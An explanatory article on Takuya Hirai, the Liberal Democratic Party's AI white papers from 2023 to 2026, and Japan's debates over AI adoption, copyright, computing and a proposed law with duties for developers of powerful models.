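# Takuya Hirai and the Liberal Democratic Party's AI White Papers

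## Takuya Hirai's offices and how the party's AI papers were made

Takuya Hirai (born 1958) is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. In September 2021 he became the first minister to run the country's new Digital Agency. He heads the LDP's digital headquarters, which develops party policy on data, computing and artificial intelligence (AI). A project team there, chaired by Masaaki Taira, wrote AI white papers in April 2023 and April 2024. The papers were the party's recommendations to the government and had no legal force.

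The team wanted Japan to adopt AI quickly and also came to want binding duties for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Both positions are part of the history of the AI Promotion Act, Japan's 2025 law on AI research and use.

### Broadcasting, parliament and the 2019 AI strategy

Hirai joined the advertising agency Dentsu in 1980 and in November 1987, aged 29, became chief executive of Nishinippon Broadcasting, which his family owned. According to the career summary *HIRAI Takuya* from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, he won a lower house seat as an independent in June 2000 and joined the LDP that December.

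Hirai was turning outside opinion into party policy long before ChatGPT. As chair of the LDP's special committee on IT strategy, he compiled proposals called "Digital Nippon" almost every year from 2010 to 2018. In *Disruptive なイノベーションが起きる国へ* ("Toward a country where disruptive innovation happens"), Hirai (2019) explained that he took evidence directly from people in the field because ministries would screen what reached him and might bias it. He continued to do so after joining the cabinet in October 2018, with responsibilities including IT, science and technology, space and intellectual property. At sessions called "Hirai Pitch", founders, investors and researchers presented to him in person, with officials from various bureaus in the room. The sessions were partly meant to get those officials talking to one another. Hirai complained in the article that Japan, including its ministries,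 worked in silos.

During that term the government adopted two documents that it was still building on when ChatGPT was released. One of them, the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, derives seven principles from three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability). The principles are human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. The human-centred principle forbids uses of AI that infringe constitutional rights and leaves people to decide for themselves how to use the technology.

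Hirai took these principles through government but did not draft them. A ministerial council adopted them at a 27-minute meeting on the morning of 29 March 2019, recorded in the Cabinet Office's *第４回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録* (2019). Hirai presented the draft, asked whether the ministers would adopt it as it stood, heard no objection and moved on to smart cities. Yuichiro Anzai, who chaired the government's AI experts, credited the principles to about a year of work led by a Professor Sudo. Anzai named himself, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and one other expert as the main people behind a proposed AI strategy. Yoshihide Suga, then chief cabinet secretary and chair of the council, told Hirai to turn that proposal into government policy by the summer.

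The result was the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2019), or AI Strategy 2019, which the same council adopted on 11 June. It was mainly a training plan. The minister's own two-page outline, *ＡＩ戦略 2019（案）* (Hirai, 2019), set yearly targets for 2025: basic AI literacy for all one million high-school students and all 500,000 students in universities and technical colleges, applied skills for 250,000 people, and 2,000 experts, 100 of them at the top level. According to an English outline, the Council of Europe's *Japanʼs AI Strategy and Society Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2020), the 250,000 was half of all college graduates. Hirai also listed a national research network and five priority fields for using AI: health care, agriculture, disaster resilience, transport and logistics, and regional smart cities.

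Hirai had told the council that he wanted to lead the international discussion by presenting the principles at the G20. The G20's digital ministers endorsed AI principles in Japan that June, but they took them from the OECD's recommendation of the previous month, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles*. The Japanese text was therefore at most one influence among several.

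The principles are soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that organisations follow voluntarily, as opposed to hard law, which is legally binding. Japan chose soft law for AI in 2019 and stayed with it in the belief that early regulation would hold back innovation. Binding rules applied to AI only through existing statutes for particular fields, such as medicine and transport.

### The Digital Agency

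Hirai left the cabinet in 2019 and returned in autumn 2020, when Suga, by then prime minister, made him minister for digital transformation. He had no digital ministry to run yet, but Suga's government was planning one as a flagship policy to deal with the silos Hirai had complained about. Ministries and local governments ran separate information systems that did not work together. The new agency was to integrate the national systems, standardise the local ones, and let people give the state each piece of information only once.

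The Digital Agency opened on 1 September 2021 with about 600 staff, some 130 of them from private companies. Hirai was the minister responsible for founding it. He held the digital, IT policy and national ID number portfolios during the year of preparation, then led the agency for its first five weeks, until the Suga cabinet left office on 4 October.

In late September 2021 The Japan Times reported that the telecoms group NTT had treated Hirai to expensive meals on 2 October and 4 December 2020, hosted by its president, Jun Sawada. The meals were controversial because Hirai was already the minister in charge of the government's IT policy.

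### Who did what

After leaving office, Hirai worked on digital policy within the party. In May 2023 he was head of its digital headquarters and Taira chaired the headquarters' AI project team, according to a party notice that the blogger nishio reposted in English translation. Taira ran a family fruit and vegetable wholesale business before entering parliament in 2005, according to the Digital Agency's *TAIRA Masaaki*, and served as digital minister from October 2024 to October 2025. Akihisa Shiozaki, another lower-house member, was the team's executive director, according to a CNET Japan article, excerpted by nishio in *We won’t build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, about a talk at a Tokyo conference in summer 2023.

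Outside lawyers helped write the first paper, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023). In the draft, the team thanks a working group for a great deal of help in sorting the issues and writing the text. Four of the group's five members were lawyers. Hiroyuki Sanbe, Jun Okada and Keiji Tonomura worked at large commercial firms, and the fourth lawyer ran the secretariat. The fifth member came from the consultancy McKinsey. Sanbe (2023), in *AI White Paper*, a notice on the website of Sanbe's law firm, also describes the recommendations as coming from the working group.

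Hirai was responsible for the papers only as head of the parent body. He was well placed to support them, and the team's way of working resembles his own during the "Digital Nippon" years, but neither fact makes him their author.

Hirai still led the headquarters in October 2026, by which time the party had renamed it the AI and Digital Society Promotion Headquarters. At its first meeting under that name, on 13 October, members questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, about cyberattacks. Hirai told the members that attackers had very probably used AI in recent incidents (春夏冬, 2026, *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取*).

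### Seven hearings

The party set up the project team on 3 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, and the team held its first hearing the same day. Six more followed by 23 March:

| Date (2023) | Subject | Who spoke |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office, Digital Agency, Hiroyuki Sanbe |
| 17 February | Japan's strategy | Yutaka Matsuo (University of Tokyo), Kazuto Ataka (Keio University and Z Holdings) |
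| 22 February | Regulation | An association of AI contract-review companies, Digital Agency |
| 3 March | Progress, risk and governance | Joichi Ito (Chiba Institute of Technology), Kojin Oshiba (Robust Intelligence) |
| 14 March | Data and computing power | Hiroaki Kitano (Sony Computer Science Laboratories), Toru Nishikawa (Preferred Networks) |
| 17 March | ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft; personal AI | Microsoft Japan, Koiti Hasida (University of Tokyo) |
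| 23 March | World trends | Ren Ito (Stability AI) |

Matsuo told the politicians that he expected AI to affect nearly all existing white-collar work. Kitano compared what was happening to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. The team put both remarks on the first page of its argument.

The process was quick and fairly narrow. Most of the speakers built, sold or researched AI or advised on its regulation, and the list includes no trade union, consumer group or artists' organisation. The team later consulted more widely, and by April 2024 it had, by the party's count, held discussions with more than 80 experts. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned of severe risks from advanced AI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia.

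### From party paper to government policy

The team had a draft a week after the last hearing. Sanbe's firm announced its publication on 30 March 2023, although the copy on Taira's website is still stamped "strictly confidential". The file of the final summary, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), is dated 13 April. The paper then went to the party's Policy Research Council, which also vets government bills before the cabinet submits them to parliament. The council's approval made the paper LDP policy, as Taira announced on Twitter, and on 9 May the team handed it to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida.

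The team first asked for a new national strategy suited to what it called the new era of AI. The latest edition of the government's AI strategy was from 2022, and for 2023 the government planned only a chapter in its general innovation strategy. The team also wanted a "control tower", a single body in charge of AI policy across the ministries.

Almost at once, the Cabinet Office created something like a control tower, an AI Strategy Team to bring the ministries together. The team first met on 24 April. In May the government added an AI Strategy Council of outside experts, which CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, lists among the milestones of Japan's response to generative AI.

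The AI Strategy Team met 15 days before Kishida formally received the paper, so the handover cannot have prompted the meeting. Officials could have read the published draft and acted on it, but they also had other reasons to act. The Asia Business Daily's article *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, which relies on the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, mentions only those. Civil servants were starting to use ChatGPT, with open questions about accuracy and confidential data, and Japan was about to host the G7's digital ministers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also visited Tokyo that April.

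The new AI Strategic Council's first paper, the *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* of May 2023, supports the same conclusion. Like the party, it calls for more computing power and data for domestic developers, more use of AI inside government, and a leading role in international rule-making. It names the 2019 principles and AI Strategy 2022 as its basis but does not mention the white paper. It also compares generative AI to the internal combustion engine, as Kitano had done when speaking to the party team two months earlier. That may be coincidence, since the comparison is not unusual, but it would also be unsurprising if the same few experts were bringing the same ideas to both the party and the council.

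The overlap in people is easier to show than the influence of the text. Matsuo chaired the AI Strategy Council when it met in June 2025, and Okada, from the party's working group, was a member, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). Matsuo also chaired a new government panel on AI strategy that met that November. Its members included Okada, Kitano and Ren Ito, according to the attendance list in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回） 議事概要* (2025).

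The party has continued to use this route. In April 2026 it prepared a proposal for one trillion yen of AI investment over five years, timed for the government's summer revision of its AI plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*. A month later, a subcommittee of the same headquarters produced a successor to the white papers, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026).

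### Had the government carried out the 2023 recommendations?

The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024*, dated 11 April 2024, described the team's first paper, from a year earlier, as the start of everything, Japan's AI "Big Bang", and claimed that most of the recommendations had been realised.

The claim is the party's own, and the wording of the recommendations makes it easy to satisfy. In the March 2023 draft, the team repeatedly asked the government to "consider" a measure, "support" an activity or "continue" an investment. A ministry can do all of these without much changing. The record on more definite requests is mixed. The government set up the coordinating bodies. It also took a leading part in international rule-making through the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, though it would probably have done so anyway as that year's G7 host.

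It is harder to say that the call for a new national strategy was met. In 2023 the council produced a tentative summary, and the general innovation strategy covered generative AI, as the Digital Watch's *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* describes. That is close to the arrangement the team had complained about. A statutory AI plan and a headquarters of all ministers under the prime minister came only with the 2025 law, described in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*. In that bill summary, officials still justified the law by saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI. In January 2026, the Cabinet Office (2026) was still urging the country to "build and execute a national strategy for AI".

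The recommendation on law had made the least visible progress. In 2023 the team asked for concrete work on measures, including legislation, in three areas: serious human rights violations, national security, and improper interference in democratic processes. The council's experts preferred to have companies assess their own risks first, then to apply existing law, and to look at other countries' approaches if that proved insufficient. By April 2024 the government had founded an AI Safety Institute and issued guidelines for business, but it still relied on soft law. That February, volunteers from the team's working group had outlined their own bill.

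## The case for rapid adoption and domestic AI development

### Foreign models now, Japanese capacity later

The party's AI project team argued in 2023 that Japan was already behind and should not wait for a Japanese rival to ChatGPT. IMD, a Swiss business school, ranked the country 29th of 63 for digital competitiveness. ChatGPT runs on a foundation model, a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Foundation models had tended to improve with more training data and computing power, which favoured companies that could pay for very large training runs. Most of those companies were American, and the team thought a Japanese competitor was unlikely in the near future.

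The team therefore wanted companies and ministries to start building services on foreign models immediately, while the government paid for the skills, data and computing power that Japanese developers needed to make their own. According to the article nishio excerpted, Shiozaki described the policy that summer by saying, "We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore." American aircraft sank the Yamato, one of the two largest battleships ever built, in 1945. In Japan the ship often stands for an enormous state project that comes too late to be useful.

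The Liberal Democratic Party team argued in its 2024 paper that using AI and developing it would help each other, because organisations that use AI collect data and learn what people need from it, and developers require both. But this helps Japanese developers only if they can get the data. In 2026, a successor group in the party wrote that the newest self-driving systems improve as they accumulate driving data, so if Japan relies on foreign systems, only the foreign companies' models get better. Office software carries a similar risk, although customers can at least negotiate over who may train on their data.

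The 2023 team proposed pilots in government offices for drafting answers to parliamentary questions and checking application forms. Officials in Tokyo write most of the answers that ministers read out in parliament, often late the night before, and they have years of earlier answers to work from. Both tasks are reasonable places to start because an official can review the result before it has any effect. That review needs to be careful, since a false statement in parliament or a wrongly rejected form is worse than a delay.

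The government moved fairly quickly to provide computing power. By June 2024, a national research institute was letting developers reserve 40 to 80 nodes of its ABCI system for up to 60 days to build large language models, according to *How AI will transform Science, Technology and Innovation* (2024), from the education and science ministry (MEXT). Another project used the supercomputer Fugaku to work out how to train such models efficiently. Sixty days is enough for a training run, but not for the experiments that a large AI company runs continuously.

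The government wanted to leave the choice of models to private companies. In May 2023 its expert council called for "unconventional" support for generative AI, but said this support should rely on private companies and respect market principles as far as possible, according to an English summary from Japan's Cabinet Office.

### Sam Altman's visit

On 10 April 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman met Prime Minister Kishida and spoke to the team about uses of ChatGPT. The team had already published its draft white paper in March, so the visit cannot have prompted it.

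Altman brought seven offers to Japan, and Shiozaki made the list public. OpenAI would give Japanese material more weight in training, share know-how, and provide early access to features of GPT-4 such as image analysis. It would also look at ways to keep sensitive data inside the country, train young researchers and students, and strengthen its presence in Japan. Hirokazu Matsuno, then chief cabinet secretary, said the same day that the government would consider using such tools if it could resolve concerns about privacy and cybersecurity.

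The offers suited a strategy of building on foreign models and addressed two obvious worries about it, the models' weak Japanese and data leaving the country. They also suited OpenAI, which stood to gain a large customer. OpenAI presented its products to the team again in February 2024 and opened a Tokyo office that April, with a version of GPT-4 tuned for Japanese. The hearing list in the 2024 paper also includes Google, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, along with the Japanese developers NEC, SoftBank and NTT.

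### The "world's most AI-friendly country"

A year after the first paper, the Liberal Democratic Party team was more hopeful about Japanese models. Several large companies, startups and research institutes had released their own. The team now wanted Japan to become the "world's most AI-friendly country", which it defined as the country that best understands AI and where AI is easiest to research, develop and put to use. The government later adopted the slogan, which is a heading in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the first under the 2025 law.

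The team attributed organisations' slow adoption of AI mostly to management problems. Many organisations did not know what AI could do for them, had nobody in charge of introducing it, or worried about breaking a rule. The team proposed that organisations appoint a chief AI officer, an executive who would lead adoption. It wanted the government to encourage these appointments through its ratings of listed companies' digital efforts and through labour-market reform. For companies worried about the rules, it asked ministries to clarify how existing law applied and to answer questions quickly.

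Civil servants could not make much use of AI without knowing which information they were allowed to enter, so the team asked for new guidelines on confidential data. It also wanted ministries and local governments to run hackathons and share what worked.

The team still wanted Japan to catch up with the United States in large general-purpose models, but it put at least as much hope in alternatives such as small models, combinations of models, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. It named cars, robots and materials as fields where Japan was already strong, and medicine, finance and agriculture as fields that mattered for national security. This is a sensible way for a country with less computing power to compete, unless the large general models become better at the specialised tasks too. The party's 2026 subcommittee conceded that this might happen and concluded that Japan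 had to move fast.

Developers in Japan also had less text to use, since far less exists in Japanese than in English. The team proposed a permanent scheme for supplying government data to developers, and a larger collection of good Japanese web text for "appropriate" developers. It also suggested collecting data in the languages of developing countries, training models on it in Japan, and offering those countries the models.

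The team wanted computing to be a shared resource. It asked the government to expand ABCI, start on a successor to Fugaku that would be good at AI as well as simulation, and help finance private data centres. It cited a forecast that Japanese demand for servers and storage would grow by 15.8% a year until 2030, against 12.9% worldwide. All of this needs electricity, preferably low-carbon, but the team was vague about supply, asking the government to "consider" doing as much as possible to secure cheap power quickly within Japan's constraints.

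### Autonomy without excessive dependence

The team wanted Japan to keep its autonomy in computing "without excessive dependence" on foreign countries. It wanted data centres in Japan to keep important data safe, respond faster to nearby users, and maintain supply in an emergency. It also wanted enough Japanese specialists to run them.

This autonomy was modest, since a data centre in Japan can still use American chips and run an American model. The team knew that AI chips were scarce worldwide, and described the computing market as an oligopoly in a diagram.

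In 2026 the party's subcommittee gave the idea a sharper form under the name "AI sovereignty". It called self-sufficiency at every level, from chips to applications, unrealistic. Japan should instead secure control, or at least the ability to switch suppliers, in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, and use the world's best technology elsewhere. The subcommittee applied this to particular cases:

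- Data centres for government, critical infrastructure, sensitive data and real-time control should preferably be in Japan. Other users could rely on centres abroad.
- Military command systems might connect to allies' software, but Japan had to control the core that stores sensitive data and decides who has access.
- The government's own AI service should be able to change models, so that no single vendor could hold it hostage.

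The subcommittee also wanted other countries to depend on Japan. Japanese companies have 28% of the world market for chip-making equipment, second to the United States, and 78% of the market for photoresist, a light-sensitive material used in making chips. That gives Japan some bargaining power, but only while customers cannot find another supplier. The subcommittee noted that Japanese companies' share of the equipment market was tending to fall.

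### Hirai's argument for a steadier pace

Hirai made his own case in May 2024, in a signed foreword to *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* ("Digital Nippon 2024"), the wider policy paper of the Liberal Democratic Party's digital headquarters. Japan had by then fallen to 32nd in the digital ranking. Hirai wrote that this showed not only a technical delay but also an inability to adapt to a new era.

Hirai nevertheless saw an advantage in being late. Japan could study what had gone wrong elsewhere and find its own way, which he called *deji-dō*, "the digital way". He wanted technology that was kind to people and left nobody behind, and he contrasted this with widening inequality in the West and China. He wrote that runners who start too fast tire, whereas Japan could be a "front-runner a lap behind". He said the country was steadily preparing for generative AI.

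This is in tension with the AI team's paper of six weeks earlier, which warned that competition was intensifying and little time remained. Japan could act on both by adopting foreign tools quickly and changing its institutions more carefully. But Hirai did not explain how a country a lap behind would catch up in a technology where the leaders' advantages in data and computing tend to grow. The foreword's argument is stronger for public services, where copying a proven system is often cheaper than inventing one.

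In the rest of the document, the headquarters, under Hirai's leadership, agrees with the AI team on domestic models. It calls for stronger research, including on language models that are good at Japanese. It also asks the government not to let rules on personal data, intellectual property or particular industries discourage innovative businesses.

### Copyright and training data

Japanese copyright law was already generous to AI developers. Under Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, anyone may use a work without permission, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or let others enjoy them. The article gives data analysis as an example. A company that copies a million novels so that software can extract statistical patterns therefore needs no licence, even if it will sell the resulting model.

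The exception does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, considering the kind of work and the circumstances. The standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The exception also does not protect developers who also want their model to reproduce the creative expression in its training material, for instance by training it intensively on one illustrator's pictures to get near-copies. It covers training but not publishing the model's outputs, which can infringe copyright under the ordinary rules if they are similar to an existing work and derive from it.

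In early 2024 a government copyright panel set out this reading in guidance and left the law unchanged. The Liberal Democratic Party team praised the decision. It thought rigid rules would lag behind such a fast-changing technology, and it wanted companies to know what the law allowed so that they would not hold back out of caution. It also expected technical measures and contracts to address some of the problems. None of the 33 hearings the team listed between April 2023 and March 2024 included an organisation of artists, authors or newspapers.

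Those groups objected strongly. In a joint statement in August 2023, the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association and three bodies representing publishers and photographers argued that lawmakers had not foreseen generative AI when they wrote the exception in 2018, and that nobody could tell what "unreasonable" harm meant. The 2024 guidance partly addressed the second complaint by giving examples, but it does not bind the courts. It could not address the first, because only parliament can say whether it would have passed the same exception had it known about ChatGPT. The team preferred not to reopen that question.

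Many illustrators object that a model can learn their style from their own pictures and then compete with them. The usual reply is that copyright has never protected style, and that protecting it would also stop human artists from learning from one another. This is a good legal argument, but it does not address the economic objection, because no human imitator can produce thousands of pictures an hour.

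In July 2024, the newspapers' association also complained that search services now use AI to answer questions from news articles, which gives readers less reason to visit newspapers' sites. The law favors newspapers more here, because Article 30-4 does not cover a service that shows users the creative expression of an article. But copyright does not protect facts, so a service that restates the news in different words may draw readers away without infringing copyright.

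By 2026 the party had moved somewhat closer to the creators' position. The subcommittee heard from a copyright-clearance association and from groups concerned about AI imitations of voices. In its paper, the party acknowledged growing concern after a foreign company's video generator produced content resembling famous Japanese works. It admitted that few rights holders in Japan had enforced their rights in court and asked the government to find out what stopped them. It also said the Cabinet Office should ask providers whose services frequently produce infringing material to prevent it and to explain what they trained on. The subcommittee also wanted model licensing contracts and discussion of whether binding law should protect performers' voices.

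The subcommittee described licensing and enforcement as complementary, and pointed to licence deals abroad that had followed lawsuits. In Japan, the exception in Article 30-4 makes lawsuits less likely to lead to such deals, because a developer that may train on published work for free has little reason to pay for it, except to get material it cannot otherwise reach or to avoid a dispute over outputs. The subcommittee did not propose changing the article.

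### AI White Paper 2.0

Taira led this work too. The programme for a conference talk, *AI & Blockchain*, lists him as chair of the AI and web3 subcommittee, which wrote the new paper. Two lawyers from the 2023 working group, Okada and Tonomura, helped again. The subcommittee issued an overview in April 2026. The full Japanese text, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), is dated 19 May. The party released it as part of that year's "Digital Nippon" package, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026).

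The Liberal Democratic Party's white papers had shifted their focus from chatbots to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The party now wanted Japan to become an "AI-driven nation", with institutions redesigned on the assumption that such systems exist. Its main argument for hurrying was that Japan had more to gain from automation than other countries because of its ageing population and labour shortages.

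The subcommittee was more open about the drawbacks than its predecessors. It expected job losses and unstable wages, cited research suggesting that inexperienced young workers would suffer most, and said that the transformation could not happen without retraining and a stronger safety net. Its proposals were mild by comparison: regular studies of the labour market, better retraining courses, and improved job matching at public employment offices.

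The party's largest spending request in the paper was a trillion yen over five years specifically for AI in scientific research, including AI agents and automated research systems. The subcommittee also wanted 3,000 AI-driven research projects within three years and at least 3,000 advanced AI researchers within five.

The 2026 budget already included another 387.3 billion yen for a foundation model for robots and other machines. The subcommittee wanted this project to produce a base for AI agents by 2027 that would match the world's top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of AI tests. This target is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If a domestic general-purpose model is not the goal, Japan does not obviously need to match the best ones within a year or so, and the subcommittee did not explain how it could.

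By then, government offices had gone well beyond pilots. According to a Digital Agency presentation, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered in December 2025 that more than 100,000 officials be given access to Gennai, the state's internal AI service, from May 2026. The subcommittee expected about 180,000 users. It wanted Gennai to run agents within the year and let officials build small applications by describing them in ordinary language.

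The legal requests followed from the move to AI agents. Japanese law assumes that a person or company makes a contract or files an application, so it is unclear who is bound or liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. The subcommittee proposed a standing commission at the Digital Agency to review laws and guidelines across all ministries at once. It also asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that ignore requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act in bad faith. That article is the basis for government investigations, guidance and requests for information.

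Some of this soon appeared in government policy. On 7 July 2026 the government decided to set up a council to overhaul the legal framework for AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). It planned to do this by reorganising an existing reform council, which had presented its work to the subcommittee in April. A week later the cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), whose draft had included "AI sovereignty", the expansion of Gennai, and AI for robots and specialised industries. Officials had been briefing the subcommittee on their own AI plans since October 2025, so the party may have taken some of these ideas from the government.

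## The case for binding duties on developers of the most powerful models

### Doubts about soft law in 2023

The Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team was already questioning Japan's reliance on soft law in its first white paper. In its April 2023 summary, the team warned that language models mix plausible falsehoods into their answers and could help spread sophisticated fake information. It thought the time had come to reconsider the gap between Japan's approach and Western regulation.

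The team had asked for work on possible legislation covering human rights violations, national security and interference in democracy. Voluntary guidelines are weakest in these areas because a hostile government or a fraudster has no reason to follow them.

The team also worried that Japan could be isolated if it went its own way while Europe and the United States were writing rules. Japanese companies would still have to obey foreign rules when they sold abroad, but Japan would have less say in them.

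### The Hiroshima AI Process

Prime Minister Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in May 2023 after its summit in that city. In October the G7 published 11 guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, along with a voluntary code of conduct based on them. In December it extended the principles to everyone who designs, supplies or uses such systems, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and sharing information about vulnerabilities, according to a 2025 factsheet from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI).

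Under the code, organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models, should test for risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. They should also adopt risk-management policies, protect their models from theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The rest of the code covers safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and safeguards for personal data and intellectual property.

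Nobody can punish a company for ignoring the code. In December 2024 the G7 agreed to check compliance through an online OECD questionnaire for developers, but answering it is also voluntary.

Each country can decide whether to enforce the code by law or leave it to self-regulation. The G7 could hardly have agreed on anything stricter, because the European Union was finishing its AI Act while the United States relied on company pledges and an executive order.

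Kishida and his officials negotiated all this. The party team mostly listened, and its 2023 hearing list includes several ministry briefings on the process. For Japan itself, officials chose guidelines, and in June 2023 the government's expert council told two ministries to merge and update the existing ones. The result follows the Hiroshima code, as CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* describes.

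On 14 December 2023 the Liberal Democratic Party's digital headquarters, which Hirai led, asked the government to work towards legislation to make sure companies followed the guidelines.

### The responsible AI bill

On 16 February 2024 five volunteers from the team's working group presented an outline of such a law, the "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI (tentative name)". Two of them, Okada and Tonomura, were lawyers who had helped with the 2023 paper. The others were two more lawyers and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. Hirai was not one of the drafters, and neither their slides nor the April white paper contains a statement by him about the bill. The closest thing to one is the headquarters' request in December, which was a collective document.

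In their slides for the Liberal Democratic Party team, the drafters gave two reasons for a law. If an American model caused serious trouble, its developer would deal first with the American and European authorities, which could compel it to answer, and Japan would get less information and get it later. If a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offered a powerful model in Japan, the government might know nothing about the model's training data or security, and so could not assess the risk.

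The state would designate developers of foundation models "of a certain scale and purpose". The drafters suggested considering the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, and whether the model was general-purpose, but they did not set the test. They also left open whether developers would have to notify the state first, and whether the law would cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

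A designated developer would have seven duties:

- test its AI for safety in especially high-risk areas, both internally and with outsiders, for example by "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights, the files that contain a trained model
- have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them
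- adopt a way of telling users when generative AI is in use
- publish its AI's capabilities and limits
- promote research on the risks of AI to society

These duties come from seven of the eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the US government in 2023. The omitted commitment was to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The law would state the duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a third party such as AISI. The state would review the reports, hear from interested parties, publish its assessment and, in some cases, demand corrections. If a developer broke its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand information and inspect its premises. Violations could lead to administrative fines or criminal penalties, with the amounts to be decided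 later.

The proposed rules would have been lighter than a licensing system. Developers would not have needed permission to release a model, and the drafters did not envisage banning models or services because of their content, according to *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), a law firm newsletter from the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute.

#### How it would treat two developers

The state would almost certainly designate a large American company whose general-purpose model Japanese banks use over the internet. If the company had signed the American pledges, it would already have promised to do nearly everything on the list, so the main changes would be the regular reports and the threat of punishment.

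Inspection would be harder because the important staff and computers would probably be in the United States, where Japanese officials have no right to enter a building. Japan could put pressure on a local subsidiary, and a company that wanted to keep its Japanese customers would probably cooperate. But a foreign developer with no office in Japan that lets anyone download its model would have much less to lose. This is a serious gap, since the drafters were worried about companies outside the Hiroshima process.

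None of the seven duties would apply to a small Japanese startup that trains a modest model to summarise medical records. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute reported that the bill was not meant to cover small models or startups. The startup would still have to follow the existing law on medical data, and the government would expect it to follow the voluntary guidelines. The drafters did not settle whether the startup would count as a developer if it further trained a large foreign model.

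#### Objections to the bill

Parameter count is a poor measure of danger, because newer small models can often do what only large ones once could. A developer's youth is not a good sign of safety either. Anthropic was only about three years old when the drafters presented the outline. Testing what a model can do would be better, but the state would need people able to run the tests.

The division of labour between the state and industry is also open to criticism, because developers would help write the standards for judging their own conduct. The drafters justified this by arguing that officials cannot keep up with the technical details, which is probably true. They cited Japan's law on digital platforms as a precedent for shared regulation.

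Many people objected to new rules in general. CSIS's *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7* warned that regulation may stifle innovation and that incompatible national rules are costly for business and society. The bill dealt fairly well with incompatibility by copying promises that the biggest companies had already made. But one argument for it, that Japan was falling behind the other major powers, soon weakened when President Donald Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

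In April 2024 the party team endorsed the bill's direction but not its text. In the English summary of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024 New Strategies in Stage II*, the team called for "the minimum necessary legal framework for AI models with extremely high risks". It wanted the government to study the law's scope and duties further in light of developments abroad.

Japan appeared at the time to be heading for comprehensive AI rules, according to MoFo Tech's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025*. By December 2024 the drafters also had seats on government bodies, Okada on the AI Strategy Council and Ikegai and Tonomura on the panel studying AI legislation, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). Even so, the AI Promotion Act of 2025 has neither the designation system nor the penalties.

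### "Minimum necessary" law

The Liberal Democratic Party team argued in 2024 that regulation did not have to conflict with innovation, because people would use and develop more AI if they felt safe. Companies would assess and reduce their own risks under the guidelines, and binding law would apply only where the risk was extremely large. The government would also consider whether to revise existing law for fields such as medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

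Survey figures that the Cabinet Office used to justify the 2025 law give this argument some support:

| Country | Think current rules make AI safe to use | Use generative AI personally |
|---|---:|---:|
| China | 74% | 56% |
| Germany | 39% | 35% |
| United States | 30% | 46% |
| Japan | 13% | 9% |

Japan ranks last of the four countries in both trust in the rules and use of AI, and 77% of Japanese respondents said that AI needed regulation. But Germans trusted the rules more than Americans did and used AI less, and four countries are too few to establish that trust causes use. Duties on developers also wouldn't solve the management problems that the team mostly blamed for slow adoption. They might reassure a company worried about an unsafe model, but not one worried about its own staff leaking customer data.

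The team listed many risks, from false answers and fraud to unemployment and dependence on AI. One was that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence, with destructive results, and the team noted that experts around the world were already warning of this. One of those experts, Yoshua Bengio, had spoken to the team on 7 March 2024 about government policy for advanced AI.

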